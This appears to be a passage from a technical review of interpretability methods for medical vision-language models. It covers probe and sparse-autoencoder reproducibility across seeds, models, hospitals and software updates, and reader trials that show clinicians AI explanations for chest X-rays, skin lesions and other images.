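The figures in the table are hard to judge without knowing how common the findings are. Suppose 10% of films show the finding. A perfect model that answers "No" to a blank image would give the same answer to the blank and the real film 90% of the time. Given another patient's film, it would change its answer in only 18% of cases (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), since most pairs of films are both negative. MedGemma 27B's figures of 85.0% and 19.6% would be close to these, so they wouldn't show that it ignores the film. If half the films showed the finding, both of the perfect model's figures would be 50%, and MedGemma 27B's results would look very poor.

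A better test would swap only films with opposite labels. A perfect model would then change its answer every time, and a model whose answers don't depend on the film would never change it. Qwen2.5-VL, which never reported a pneumothorax in Kale and Bajwa's study, would score 0% for that finding.

Another result from *PSF-Med* gives clearer evidence that MedGemma 4B uses the film. Rewording reversed its answer to 44.3% of questions about whether a finding was present when the image was blank, but to 18.2% when it had the real film, so something in the film must make its answers more consistent.

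The answer may depend on something in the image other than the disease. A blank image removes the lungs, chest drain, text markers and patient's build all at once, and another patient's film changes them all together. To find out which of them matters, an auditor has to change one thing and leave the rest alone, as Janizek and colleagues did with ink on skin. A model can also depend on the image and still misread it. Mall and colleagues gave Harrison.Rad 1.5 a computer-generated chest X-ray with an apple in it. The model reported a breast implant and kept that answer when they challenged it.

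Image tests also don't show a developer what to repair. The hospital's VLM answered "No" for the film of the young man with the small pneumothorax. Suppose the hospital digitally removes the trapped air from the film and the answer is still "No", with the same probability. The hospital has learned, without looking inside the model, that the visible pneumothorax had no influence on the answer. But the image encoder may have missed the faint line, the connector may have averaged it away, or the language model may have received it but not used it. Each fault needs a different repair, and the developer has to look inside the model to tell them apart.

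## Repeating results across architectures, training runs and hospitals

A developer who patches one version of MedGemma on MIMIC-CXR films gets a result about that version and those films. Before anyone relies on the result at another hospital or for next year's model, someone has to check whether it still holds. A researcher can change the films, the random starting point, the fine-tuned model, its backbone (the pretrained model underneath) or the hospital, and each change reveals a different mistake.

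| What the researcher changes | What agreement makes unlikely | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The films used to fit the probe, on the same model | A lucky choice of films | A shortcut present in both sets of films |
| The random seed | An accident of the starting point | Anything in the data or the method |
| The fine-tune, on the same backbone | A quirk of one fine-tune | A quirk inherited from the backbone |
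| The backbone | A quirk of one design or its pretraining | Shared training data, or a flaw in the experiment |
| The hospital or scanner | Local devices, reporting habits and image processing | A shortcut that hospitals share, such as chest drains |

Agreement across models is weak evidence if the experiment is flawed. Zhang's patching experiments gave almost the same null result on three backbones, but the donor images made a null result almost inevitable. Models fine-tuned from the same backbone can also give different results, as Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision did for pneumothorax, although most of the matched pairs in MedProb barely differed.

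Fitting a new probe at a second hospital tests whether the model also encodes the finding in that hospital's images. Far fewer studies test whether the original probe works there with its weights and cut-off unchanged, as a hospital that installs a vendor's probe would need it to.

### Atelectasis vectors from two collections

Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, changed both the films and the hospital. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds chest X-rays, so their results are not about a diagnostic model. They fitted concept vectors to batches of 500 films, half of them labelled for atelectasis, and compared the vectors by cosine similarity.

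| Comparison | Single vectors | Averaged vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Within ChestX-ray14 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| Within CheXpert | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| Between the two collections | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| ChestX-ray14 vectors with random vectors | 0.00 | −0.02 |

A cosine of 0.27 is an angle of about 75 degrees, and 0.10 is about 84 degrees, nearly a right angle. The similarities to random vectors varied by only about 0.03, so 0.10 is more than chance would usually produce. This suggests that the vectors are related, which is a much weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that they are "stable across datasets".

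Even an average similarity of 0.27 is probably too high. Its standard deviation is 0.24, which is what one would get by comparing ten vectors in all 100 combinations, including each vector with itself, where the similarity is always 1. Without those ten self-comparisons, the average falls to about 0.18 for ChestX-ray14 and 0.13 for CheXpert.

The 0.97 is also puzzling. If single vectors have a typical similarity of c, two averages of n separate vectors should have a similarity of about

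n·c / (1 + (n − 1)·c)

With c = 0.18 and n = 10, the result is 0.69. A figure of 0.97 suggests that the averages shared some vectors or films, or that each was taken over far more than ten vectors.

If the 0.97 is right anyway, averaging has removed nearly all the chance variation from the choice of films, yet the vectors from the two collections still differ by 66 degrees. That gap must have a systematic cause, such as differences in the patients, labels or image processing, so more films of the same kind wouldn't close it. "Stable" might describe the averaged vectors within one collection, but not across the two.

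Two quite different directions can both separate sick from healthy patients, so a low cosine doesn't prove that a vector is useless on another collection. Maksudov and colleagues don't report the direct test, which would be to use the ChestX-ray14 vector to find atelectasis in CheXpert films. They used vectors from both collections to draw heatmaps on ChestX-ray14 films and compared these with boxes around the disease. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the averaged ChestX-ray14 vector scored 0.04 for atelectasis and the CheXpert one scored 0.03. An existing method scored 0.10.

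### Training the same autoencoder twice

Two training runs of an SAE can end with different features because each starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. In an SAE with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the hidden states rather than as a list of what the model truly uses.

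Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, ran a larger experiment with more detailed and somewhat more encouraging results. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an old language model, using the same text in the same order. They counted a feature as found again if another SAE had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of the 16,384 features were found again in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were found again in at most 5%. The 52% isn't directly comparable with the 30%, because the SAE was an eighth of the size and the model was different.

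Stability depends heavily on the type of SAE. Those figures are for the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of features active. With the older penalty design, 81% of features were stable and only 0.3% unstable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variation in the hidden states instead of 89%. More training made the TopK features more stable up to a point, but about 8% stayed unstable.

Unstable features aren't always noise. If the hidden states vary within a plane, one run may learn a horizontal and a vertical feature, and another may learn two diagonal ones. Both pairs describe the same plane, but no feature in one run matches a feature in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features as a group covered much the same region in every run, and that deleting them did little harm to the model's predictions. This is reassuring about the SAE as a whole, but it doesn't help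 someone who has to name a single feature.

A plausible feature name doesn't reveal the problem either. When the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but automatically generated names could still score highly.

No published study appears to have counted how many features of a medical VLM's SAE reappear when the SAE is retrained with a new random seed. The wording feature in MedGemma, Feature 3818, came from one ready-made SAE, so nobody knows whether a second SAE would contain it. Wesp and colleagues found nameable features in two image models, but that doesn't show that any particular feature would reappear in a retrained SAE.

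### Comparing directions in two models

Comparing a pneumothorax direction directly with the one in another model is not a reliable check, because the numbers in the two hidden states have no common order. Suppose model A stores "effusion" in its first number and "enlarged heart" in its second, and model B does the reverse. The effusion directions are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0, even if the two models give identical answers to every question.

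More generally, anyone can rotate all the hidden states at one layer and adjust the later weights to undo the rotation. If R is the rotation, a probe's weights w become Rw and

(Rw)·(Rh) = w·h

so every score stays the same while every coordinate changes. Models also differ in size. A direction with 2,560 numbers has no cosine with one that has 4,096.

One way to compare two models is to check whether they represent the same pairs of films as similar. A researcher runs the same 1,000 films through both models, calculates how similar each pair's internal representations are in each model, and correlates the two sets of similarities. Rotating either model's representation space doesn't change the result. But the score depends mostly on large differences between films, such as body size or the direction of the X-ray beam, so it could be high even if one model's representations contained no information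 about small pneumothoraces.

Another solution is to fit a linear map from one model's hidden states to the other's and use it to transfer the probe. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) did this for truthfulness and sentiment in language models in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the performance above chance. For example, if a probe trained on the second model were right 90% of the time and guessing were right 50% of the time, the transferred probe would be right 82–86% of the time. In 11 of 12 pairs of models, steering directions lost more of their effect when transferred than probes lost of their performance.

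In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), probes transferred between language models worked reasonably well on most datasets but needed retraining for those about computer code and language. A good average over 14 chest findings could hide a similar failure for one of them.

### Three models that write chest X-ray reports

Researchers can also compare what happens in each model when they remove a feature. Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, did this with three VLMs that write chest X-ray reports: RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne. They trained separate TopK SAEs for each model and used them to look for features that affect errors in the reports.

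1. At each of four layers, they kept the roughly 500 features whose average activity differed most between the worst and the best reports.
2. They set one feature at a time to zero and had the model rewrite its reports on 100 validation cases.
3. GREEN, a language model that compares a report with the radiologist's original, counted four types of error: false findings, missed findings, wrong locations and wrong severities.
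4. If errors of a type fell when a feature was off, the feature went on the "suppress" list for that type. If they rose, it went on the "boost" list.

To steer a model, the team zeroed its suppress features and doubled its boost features. They rebuilt the hidden state with and without these edits, then added part of the difference to the original hidden state. A composite of four automatic scores, with GREEN counting for 40%, rose from 31.5 to 33.2 in RadVLM, from 33.3 to 35.7 in LLaVA-Rad and from 25.0 to 29.2 in CheXOne. The paper's abstract gives these increases as relative gains of 5.4%, 7.2% and 17.0%.

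No radiologist scored the reports. Although the method is meant to reduce hallucinations, RadVLM's false findings rose by 1,112 (21%) over 3,314 test reports. Missed findings fell by 654, but the total number of significant errors still rose by 635.

GREEN's formula explains how the score rose anyway:

GREEN = correct findings / (correct findings + errors)

A report with two correct findings and four errors scores 2/6, or 0.33. If steering turns one missed finding into a correct one, the score rises to 3/6. The model could then invent three findings and still score 3/9, the same as at the start. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the score favours recovered findings, and they attribute the extra false findings to more complete reports with some repetition. They may be right, but a radiologist would have to read the reports to confirm this. In one of their examples, steering added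 an effusion and atelectasis to the report of a normal film.

They then compared the features across models. For each model, layer and list, they took up to 100 features, noted which error type each affected most, and calculated the share for each type. The overlap between models a and b is

overlap = Σ min(a_t, b_t) / Σ max(a_t, b_t)

where a_t and b_t are the shares for error type t. If the shares are 40, 40, 10 and 10% in one model and 50, 30, 10 and 10% in the other, the overlap is 0.9/1.1, or 0.82.

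| Models | Overlap of boost features (95% interval) | Overlap of suppress features (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| RadVLM and LLaVA-Rad | 0.65 (0.60–0.75) | 0.42 (0.33–0.50) |
| RadVLM and CheXOne | 0.75 (0.56–0.94) | 0.58 (0.45–0.71) |
| LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne | 0.75 (0.65–0.80) | 0.41 (0.25–0.62) |

The average effects of boost features on the four error types were also very similar across models, with cosines of 0.91 to 0.95, while for suppress features the cosine was as low as 0.25. The team concludes that the models share the directions that improve reports, but that each hallucinates in its own way. They suggest that good reporting habits are common to the whole field, whereas a model's stock phrases depend on its training.

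That explanation is reasonable, but the overlap score compares only four percentages. Two models could score 1.0 even if the feature that reduced missed findings was about rib fractures in one and pacemakers in the other, so the result doesn't show that the models share any clinical concept. The intervals also come from resampling just four layers, and those for RadVLM and CheXOne overlap, contrary to the paper's claim that none do. Both of those models also have backbones from the Qwen family.

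The screening is a bigger problem, because zeroing 494 of the 500 features at layer 24 of RadVLM increased false findings. It seems unlikely that nearly every feature there prevents false findings. Almost any edit may disturb the model, or the 100 original reports may have happened to contain few false findings, which would make nearly any edit look harmful. If the other models react the same way, their boost features will look alike because they all reflect this general effect. Suppress features lower one error and often raise another, so their effects partly cancel when averaged, and noise influences the result more.

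Some individual effects are hard to believe. One feature was clearly active in only 152 of 9,951 reports, or about one or two in every 100. Yet zeroing it supposedly caused 23 extra missed findings in the 100 validation reports, when a typical test report has two or three in total. This might be because the feature was also active in other reports, but too weakly for the team to count, or because the measurements were unstable.

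A comparison within one model would help interpret the overlap between models. If two SAEs trained on RadVLM with different seeds, and screened on different films, had a suppress overlap of only 0.5, then an overlap of 0.41 to 0.58 between models would not be evidence of how the models differ. The extra training would take little time, since SAEs for ten layers of RadVLM took less than an hour to train on one graphics processor, but screening the features took about 20 hours.

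### Taking a probe to another scanner

*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) provides the clearest test of an unchanged probe. The researchers froze 15 image encoders and fitted linear probes to recognise five types of white blood cell in photographs from one scanner. They then applied the same probes to three other collections taken with different equipment.

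On the original scanner, every encoder's F1 score was between 0.98 and 0.997. On the other collections, the scores dropped by 34–72%. DinoBloom-L, a specialist blood-cell model, ranked first on the original scanner but tenth on the collection that differed most, scoring 0.55. Its probe misclassified most lymphocytes as neutrophils, another type of white blood cell. The original scores may be slightly too high because the team couldn't keep each patient's cells together when dividing the images, but that can't explain drops of this size.

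The probes also stayed confident, so the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy grew from 0.004 to 0.35. Rescaling the confidence with images from the original scanner only reduced the gap to 0.32, while rescaling with labelled images from the new scanner reduced it to 0.07.

Sharma and Tapadiva found that the main measurable change was a shift in the average of each number in the hidden state. A simple case shows why that matters. Suppose a new scanner adds the same list of numbers, s, to every hidden state. A yes-or-no probe now computes

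w·(h + s) + b = (w·h + b) + w·s

Every film's total moves by w·s. If w·s is −2, a film that used to total 1.2 (a probability of 77%) now totals −0.8 (31%). The order of the films hasn't changed, so the AUC is the same, but at a cut-off of 50% the probe now misses this patient. Real shifts aren't this uniform, and in the blood-cell study correcting the averages recovered only part of the loss.

The evidence for chest X-rays is weaker than it appears. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) trained a linear pneumonia classifier on frozen features from ChestX-ray14 films and tested it on films from the RSNA pneumonia challenge, where the AUC averaged 0.780 over three seeds. The RSNA films are a relabelled part of ChestX-ray14, much like those in SIIM-ACR, although Bouaziz and Chebouba treat RSNA as an unseen hospital. Their other test set, from CheXpert, had only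 eight patients with pneumonia.

Their check for hospital information is more useful. A linear probe on the same frozen features could tell ChestX-ray14 films from CheXpert films 98.9% of the time. Training the encoder to hide the source reduced this to 85.0%, but it also made the pneumonia results vary more between seeds, raising their standard deviation from 0.020 to 0.096. Models trained on tissue slides have the same problem. According to *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), every model tested tended to represent slides from the same medical centre similarly, and in all but one the centre affected this similarity more than the type of cancer did.

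Complete chest X-ray classifiers also lose accuracy on new datasets. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) report that the AUC dropped by 7–13 percentage points on another dataset, and that the best model on the original dataset wasn't the best on the other. Rafferty and Rajan found that the size of the loss depended more on the pair of datasets than on the network's design. Testing more architectures at one hospital is therefore a poor substitute for testing at a second hospital.

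In the broadest repetition of a probing result on chest X-rays, *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested five encoders, including MedGemma's, on ChestX-ray14, MIMIC-CXR and films from Emory University. They blurred a square of 4 or 8 pixels on half the films and trained new probes at each site to detect the blur from each encoder's one-vector summary of the film. The AUC was between 0.500 and 0.503, about chance level, for every encoder at every site, so a quirk of one encoder or hospital can't explain the failure.

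When the team averaged only the patches that touched the altered area, the AUC rose to almost 1.0. That result needs checking because the paper defines the local average only for altered films. If the average for clean films covered more patches, the probe could have detected the difference in averaging. A test on real nodules, masses and calcifications used regions of matching size for both groups, and the AUC was at least 0.899. The loss applies to systems that use only the summary, but it doesn't apply directly to MedGemma's language model, which receives image tokens from across the film.

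Steering has been tested in a similar way. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues took the RadVLM edits they had chosen on MIMIC-CXR and applied them unchanged to 3,307 films from Indiana University. The GREEN score rose from 49.7 to 53.6 and total errors fell by 713, although false findings again increased, by 223. The edits still have an effect at a second hospital, but it is unknown whether the features respond to the same things in the films.

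No published study seems to have tested whether a probe for a chest finding, fitted to a medical VLM's hidden states at one hospital, works unchanged at another. The claim that a VLM encodes pneumothorax has so far been tested on new films and new models, but not at a new hospital.

### What a software update does to a validated probe

Suppose a hospital validates a pneumothorax probe on layer 20 of its VLM, and the vendor then fine-tunes the model again. The hidden state still contains 2,560 numbers, so the software multiplies them by the old weights and displays a probability without any error message. But the researchers chose those weights, and the hospital chose its cut-off, for hidden states that the new model no longer produces.

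How much a model update damages a probe depends on where the probe is. MedGemma 1.5 has the same image encoder as its predecessor, so a probe on the encoder's output would give exactly the same scores on identically prepared films. A probe inside the retrained language model may give different scores. If the update shifts all the hidden states by the same amount, the AUC stays the same but the old cut-off no longer works, as with the new scanner. A vendor who reports only an unchanged AUC therefore hasn't shown that the probe still detects as many cases. If the vendor switches to a new backbone, the probe's old weights are meaningless, even if the new hidden states have the same length.

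Research on language models is somewhat encouraging. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests kept working on a successor model even though the relevant direction had moved. The paper also cites earlier work in which probes often survived instruction tuning, and a case in which an SAE trained on a base Gemma model poorly reconstructed the hidden states of the chat model made from it. Nobody appears to have published such a test for a medical VLM, although anyone could run one on the two public versions of MedGemma.

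A hospital can test its own probe by keeping a fixed set of labelled local films and running them through both versions of the model. It should compare sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off as well as the AUC. If the probe fails, engineers can refit it, but a refitted probe is a new detector and needs validating again. The probe also needs validating again if someone rewords the standard question, because the hidden state at the end of the question depends on its wording.

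Retraining a model can make evidence that it uses a finding out of date, even if the probe for that finding still works. If the vendor retrains only layers 21 to 34, the hidden states at layer 20 don't change, and neither do the probe's scores. But the later layers determine whether the information affects the answer, and the new version may have started or stopped using it. The hospital would have to repeat the patching experiment to find out.

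## Trials in which clinicians were shown explanations

Even a probe that still works after a software update and at a second hospital helps patients only if doctors who see its output make better decisions. Researchers use reader studies to test whether an aid improves decisions, comparing clinicians' diagnoses with and without the aid to a reference diagnosis. So far they have tested heatmaps, lists of visual features and written rationales.

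### How a reader study works

A reader study of an explanation needs at least one condition with the AI's answer alone and one with the same answer plus the explanation. If one group gets the answer and the explanation while the other gets no AI, an improvement might come entirely from the answer.

Researchers also have to decide who reads which cases. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) combines data on 227 radiologists and 324 chest X-ray cases from three designs. In the first, each radiologist read different cases with and without AI, so differences in case difficulty add noise to the comparison. In the second, they read every case both ways in separate sessions. In the third, they read 50 cases and then reread them with AI, so any improvement might come from reading the cases a second time.

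To measure over-reliance, a study also needs the AI to make mistakes. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) used a selected set of 50 knee X-rays on which its classifier had raised seven false alarms and missed eight cases, an accuracy of 70%. Readers would have had few chances to rely too much on a near-perfect model, and would probably have ignored a very poor one.

The reference diagnosis should be independent of the model. If researchers score doctors against the labels used to train the model, a doctor who accepts an error the model learned from those labels is scored as correct.

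Accuracy is the main outcome, but it combines two skills, together called appropriate reliance: accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Many studies also record time, confidence and trust. Higher trust can accompany worse decisions, as in this invented study, where doctors give a yes-or-no diagnosis on 100 films and the AI is right about 80 of them.

| | AI's answer alone | Answer with explanation |
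|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor accepts | 68 | 72 |
| AI right, doctor rejects | 12 | 8 |
| AI wrong, doctor accepts | 6 | 12 |
| AI wrong, doctor rejects | 14 | 8 |
| **Doctor agrees with the AI** | 74 | 84 |
| **Doctor is correct** | 82 | 80 |

With the explanation, doctors agree with the AI ten more times and would probably report more trust in it, but they make two more mistakes. Whether the explanation improves their accuracy also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI had been right about 95 films and the doctors had accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice at the same rates, the explanation would have raised their accuracy from about 84% to nearly 88%. The same explanation can therefore look harmful or helpful in a study that reports only accuracy.

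### Dermatologists shown named features

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested a model close to a concept bottleneck. The model scored features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or irregular blood vessels, and diagnosed melanoma if it detected at least two melanoma features. The explanation named the features and outlined them on the photograph.

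The trial had 116 participants, all but one of them dermatologists or dermatologists in training. Each classified the same 15 images as melanomas or moles in three rounds at least two weeks apart, first alone, then with the AI's answer, and finally with both its answer and its explanation.

| | No AI | AI's answer | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
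| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Seeing the AI's answer alone improved participants' accuracy by about six points. Adding the explanation improved it by another 0.9 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Trust in the AI rose by 17.5%, and participants' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12.3%. Agreement with wrong answers also rose, as in the invented study, but the 95% interval runs from −1.2 to 10.9 points. The model was about 81% accurate, so each participant saw only about three errors, too few to tell whether the explanation made errors harder to catch.

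Participants always saw the explanation in the last round, when they were viewing the images for the third time, so some of the extra confidence may have come from familiarity.

For moles, the model's most common reason was "melanoma simulator", because one of the dermatologists who labelled the training images had chosen it for most moles. Many participants disagreed with this reason. The trial therefore tested one labeller's habit as well as the general idea of showing named features, and cleaner labels might have led to better results.

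A later trial found a small benefit. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images while a device tracked their eyes. Their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with a standard AI. The difference was statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half of one more correct diagnosis per dermatologist across the 16 images.

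Results also differ on who benefits. Chanda and colleagues found a weak positive correlation (0.2) between experience with skin microscopy and improvement from the explanation. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports that in a 2023 chest X-ray trial by Gaube and colleagues, less experienced clinicians benefited most and experts did not benefit significantly. Using named features may require expertise that using a highlighted area doesn't, but neither trial tested this.

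Heatmaps have also added little to the AI's answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% with a heatmap as well, but the last increase was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias.

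### Models biased on purpose

An explanation could still be useful if it helped doctors notice a model's errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* by deliberately biasing some of their models. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely each of three conditions was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

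Participants assessed two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a biased one. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to see a heatmap alongside the AI's predictions. Without AI, participants' accuracy was 73.0%.

| Model | Change in accuracy, predictions alone | Change in accuracy, predictions with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
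| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmap recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost with the biased models (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), so it may have had no effect or recovered more than half of the loss. Even at the upper end of that interval, clinicians would have done better without the biased model.

The heatmaps contained clues that a model was biased. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith's account of the trial for the University of Michigan, gives the example of a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted irrelevant information such as low bone density. To notice the bias, a doctor would have to recognise that the highlighted bone has nothing to do with pneumonia and suspect that the model was using signs of age. A written label such as "signs of old age" would make the shortcut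 easier to recognise, although the trial didn't test one.

The result suggests that a faithful explanation is not enough to protect patients. A doctor can see accurate evidence that the model relied on a shortcut and still end up with the wrong diagnosis.

### Rationales written by vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) can explain its answer in words, so readers do not have to interpret a heatmap. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written explanations with heatmaps on chest X-rays. The model first predicted a finding, such as pneumonia, and then generated a rationale for it in the style of a radiology report. The rationale therefore supported the prediction whether or not the prediction was correct.

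The 85 participants were doctors and medical students. The researchers mainly recruited people who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 films, 20 in each of four conditions:

- the AI's suggestion alone
- the suggestion with a heatmap
- the suggestion with a written rationale
- the suggestion with both

The AI was correct on 70% of the films. Written rationales alone caused significant over-reliance on the AI. Adding a heatmap reduced it, and the combination was the most useful of the three kinds of explanation.

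Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate how factually correct each explanation was, separately from whether the AI's suggestion was right. Correct explanations helped participants when the suggestion was right but misled them into agreeing with it when it was wrong. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but the radiologists rated its explanations highly for correctness, and participants were more likely to accept the suggestion. Explanations with many errors helped participants notice wrong suggestions but also led them to doubt right ones.

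The panel in the invented emergency department was also correct but appeared next to a wrong answer, so making such a panel more accurate wouldn't necessarily make it safer.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result for rationales in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave everyone the same 20 cases, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. One group had no AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step rationale.

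| Output shown | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | +2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step rationale | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw the model's rationale were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its short answer (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

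The last column doesn't support that conclusion. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the rationale as with the short answer. Those given the rationale avoided more errors than the group given five diagnoses, but that comparison doesn't test whether a rationale is better than none.

GPT-4 also got one more case in 20 right when it gave a rationale. If about 90% of radiologists follow correct advice, and none would have solved that case after seeing a wrong answer, the extra case would account for 4.5 of the 7.2 percentage points. The share is probably smaller, since some would have solved it despite the wrong answer.

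Spitzer and colleagues checked in two ways whether differences in the quality of GPT-4's advice explained the rationale's advantage. The advantage remained when they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when they kept only cases on which GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the rationale had no significant effect. They argue that the second check removes the cases where the AI's support mattered most. That objection is fair, but the groups received advice of different quality in those cases, so the removed cases can't isolate the effect of the rationale.

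The "short answer" averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief explanation, while the rationale averaged 189 words, so the trial compared different amounts of explanation. GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists.

### Primary care doctors did best with the answer alone

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, got a different result with 153 primary care physicians. The physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of skin conditions. They saw an AI's prediction and confidence either alone or with a heatmap, similar images or a written rationale. Each physician saw 12 cases, and the AI diagnosed an average of 79% of them correctly.

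The physicians' first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time without AI, and 21.5 percentage points more often with it. The AI's prediction helped most when it was shown without an explanation. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an account of the published version, reports the same result for clinicians and adds that incorrect advice didn't mislead them.

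Two features of the trial weaken these claims. Each physician saw only one type of explanation, with an average of about 38 physicians per type, so modest differences between the types could be due to chance. Also, physicians who are right 11.5% of the time can't become much less accurate when the AI is wrong, so their apparent resistance to bad advice may partly reflect how hard the task was. A trial on cases they usually get right would test that resistance more strictly.

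An image classifier made the predictions, and GPT-4V, a separate model, received each prediction and wrote reasons for it. GPT-4V's text therefore could not reliably describe how the classifier reached its answer, so the trial tested plausible explanations but not faithful ones.

The same paper includes a trial in which 623 people with no medical training had to distinguish melanomas from moles. When the AI was right, seeing its answer with a rationale raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, compared with 8.6 for the answer alone. When it was wrong, the answer with a rationale lowered their accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6. The AI was right about ten of every 12 images, so adding the rationale improved accuracy overall. By these figures, it would have reduced accuracy if the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*,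 another account of the work, describes the effect as fading sharply, but not completely, with clinical training.

In both groups, when the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis did worse than people who made their own diagnosis first. A hospital could ask doctors to record a diagnosis before the AI's answer appears, without needing an explanation of that answer.

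It isn't clear why the two trials' results disagree, because the trials differed in the clinicians' expertise (radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues, physicians in Xu and colleagues), the tasks, and the sources of the rationales. Neither trial gives good evidence that a rationale helps clinicians catch an error they would have missed with the answer alone.

### Corrections made without clinicians

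Concept correction has even less evidence from clinicians. In most studies, software makes the corrections by copying in the true labels.

*Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) replaced every wrong concept in this way. Diagnostic AUC rose by 0.011 for breast masses, 0.034 for breast calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The paper describes this as an idealised version of a clinician's work, because the software can identify every wrong concept, and calls for tests with radiologists.

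*NeRD* (2026) applies the idea to a VLM that lists the features of a skin lesion before diagnosing it. In its "clinician intervention", the researchers replaced wrong statements in the model's reasoning with the true annotations and had the model diagnose the lesion again. Accuracy rose from 80.76% to 85.82%, with an average of 2.26 corrections in each of 73 cases. But the researchers corrected only cases the model had already misdiagnosed, so the corrections could not lower its accuracy. A dermatologist doesn't know which diagnoses are wrong, so she might change a correct one, as the simulated expert in Skirzyński and colleagues' robot experiment probably did.

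According to *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026), earlier work on breast ultrasound measured the effect of corrections by AUC, which can hide this kind of harm because it doesn't count how many diagnoses changed from right to wrong. A trial would need to count those changes. No published trial seems to have let clinicians edit the concepts in a concept bottleneck model and then measured their final decisions.

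### What clinicians ask for

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. They preferred a box around the abnormality combined with a written report, which they rated best for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. Despite this interest in explanations, 50% of participants trusted false AI diagnoses.

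The dermatologists who advised Chanda and colleagues asked for outlines instead of coloured heatmaps, because the heatmaps covered the lesion and they had to keep switching back to the original photograph. Chanda and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which clinicians wanted to know which characteristics determine a model's output. A probe alone can't identify these, because it shows only which characteristics the model encodes.

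*Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* reviewed 26 papers on explanations for skin-cancer AI. Seventeen included image-based explanations, and eight included text based on concepts familiar to dermatologists.

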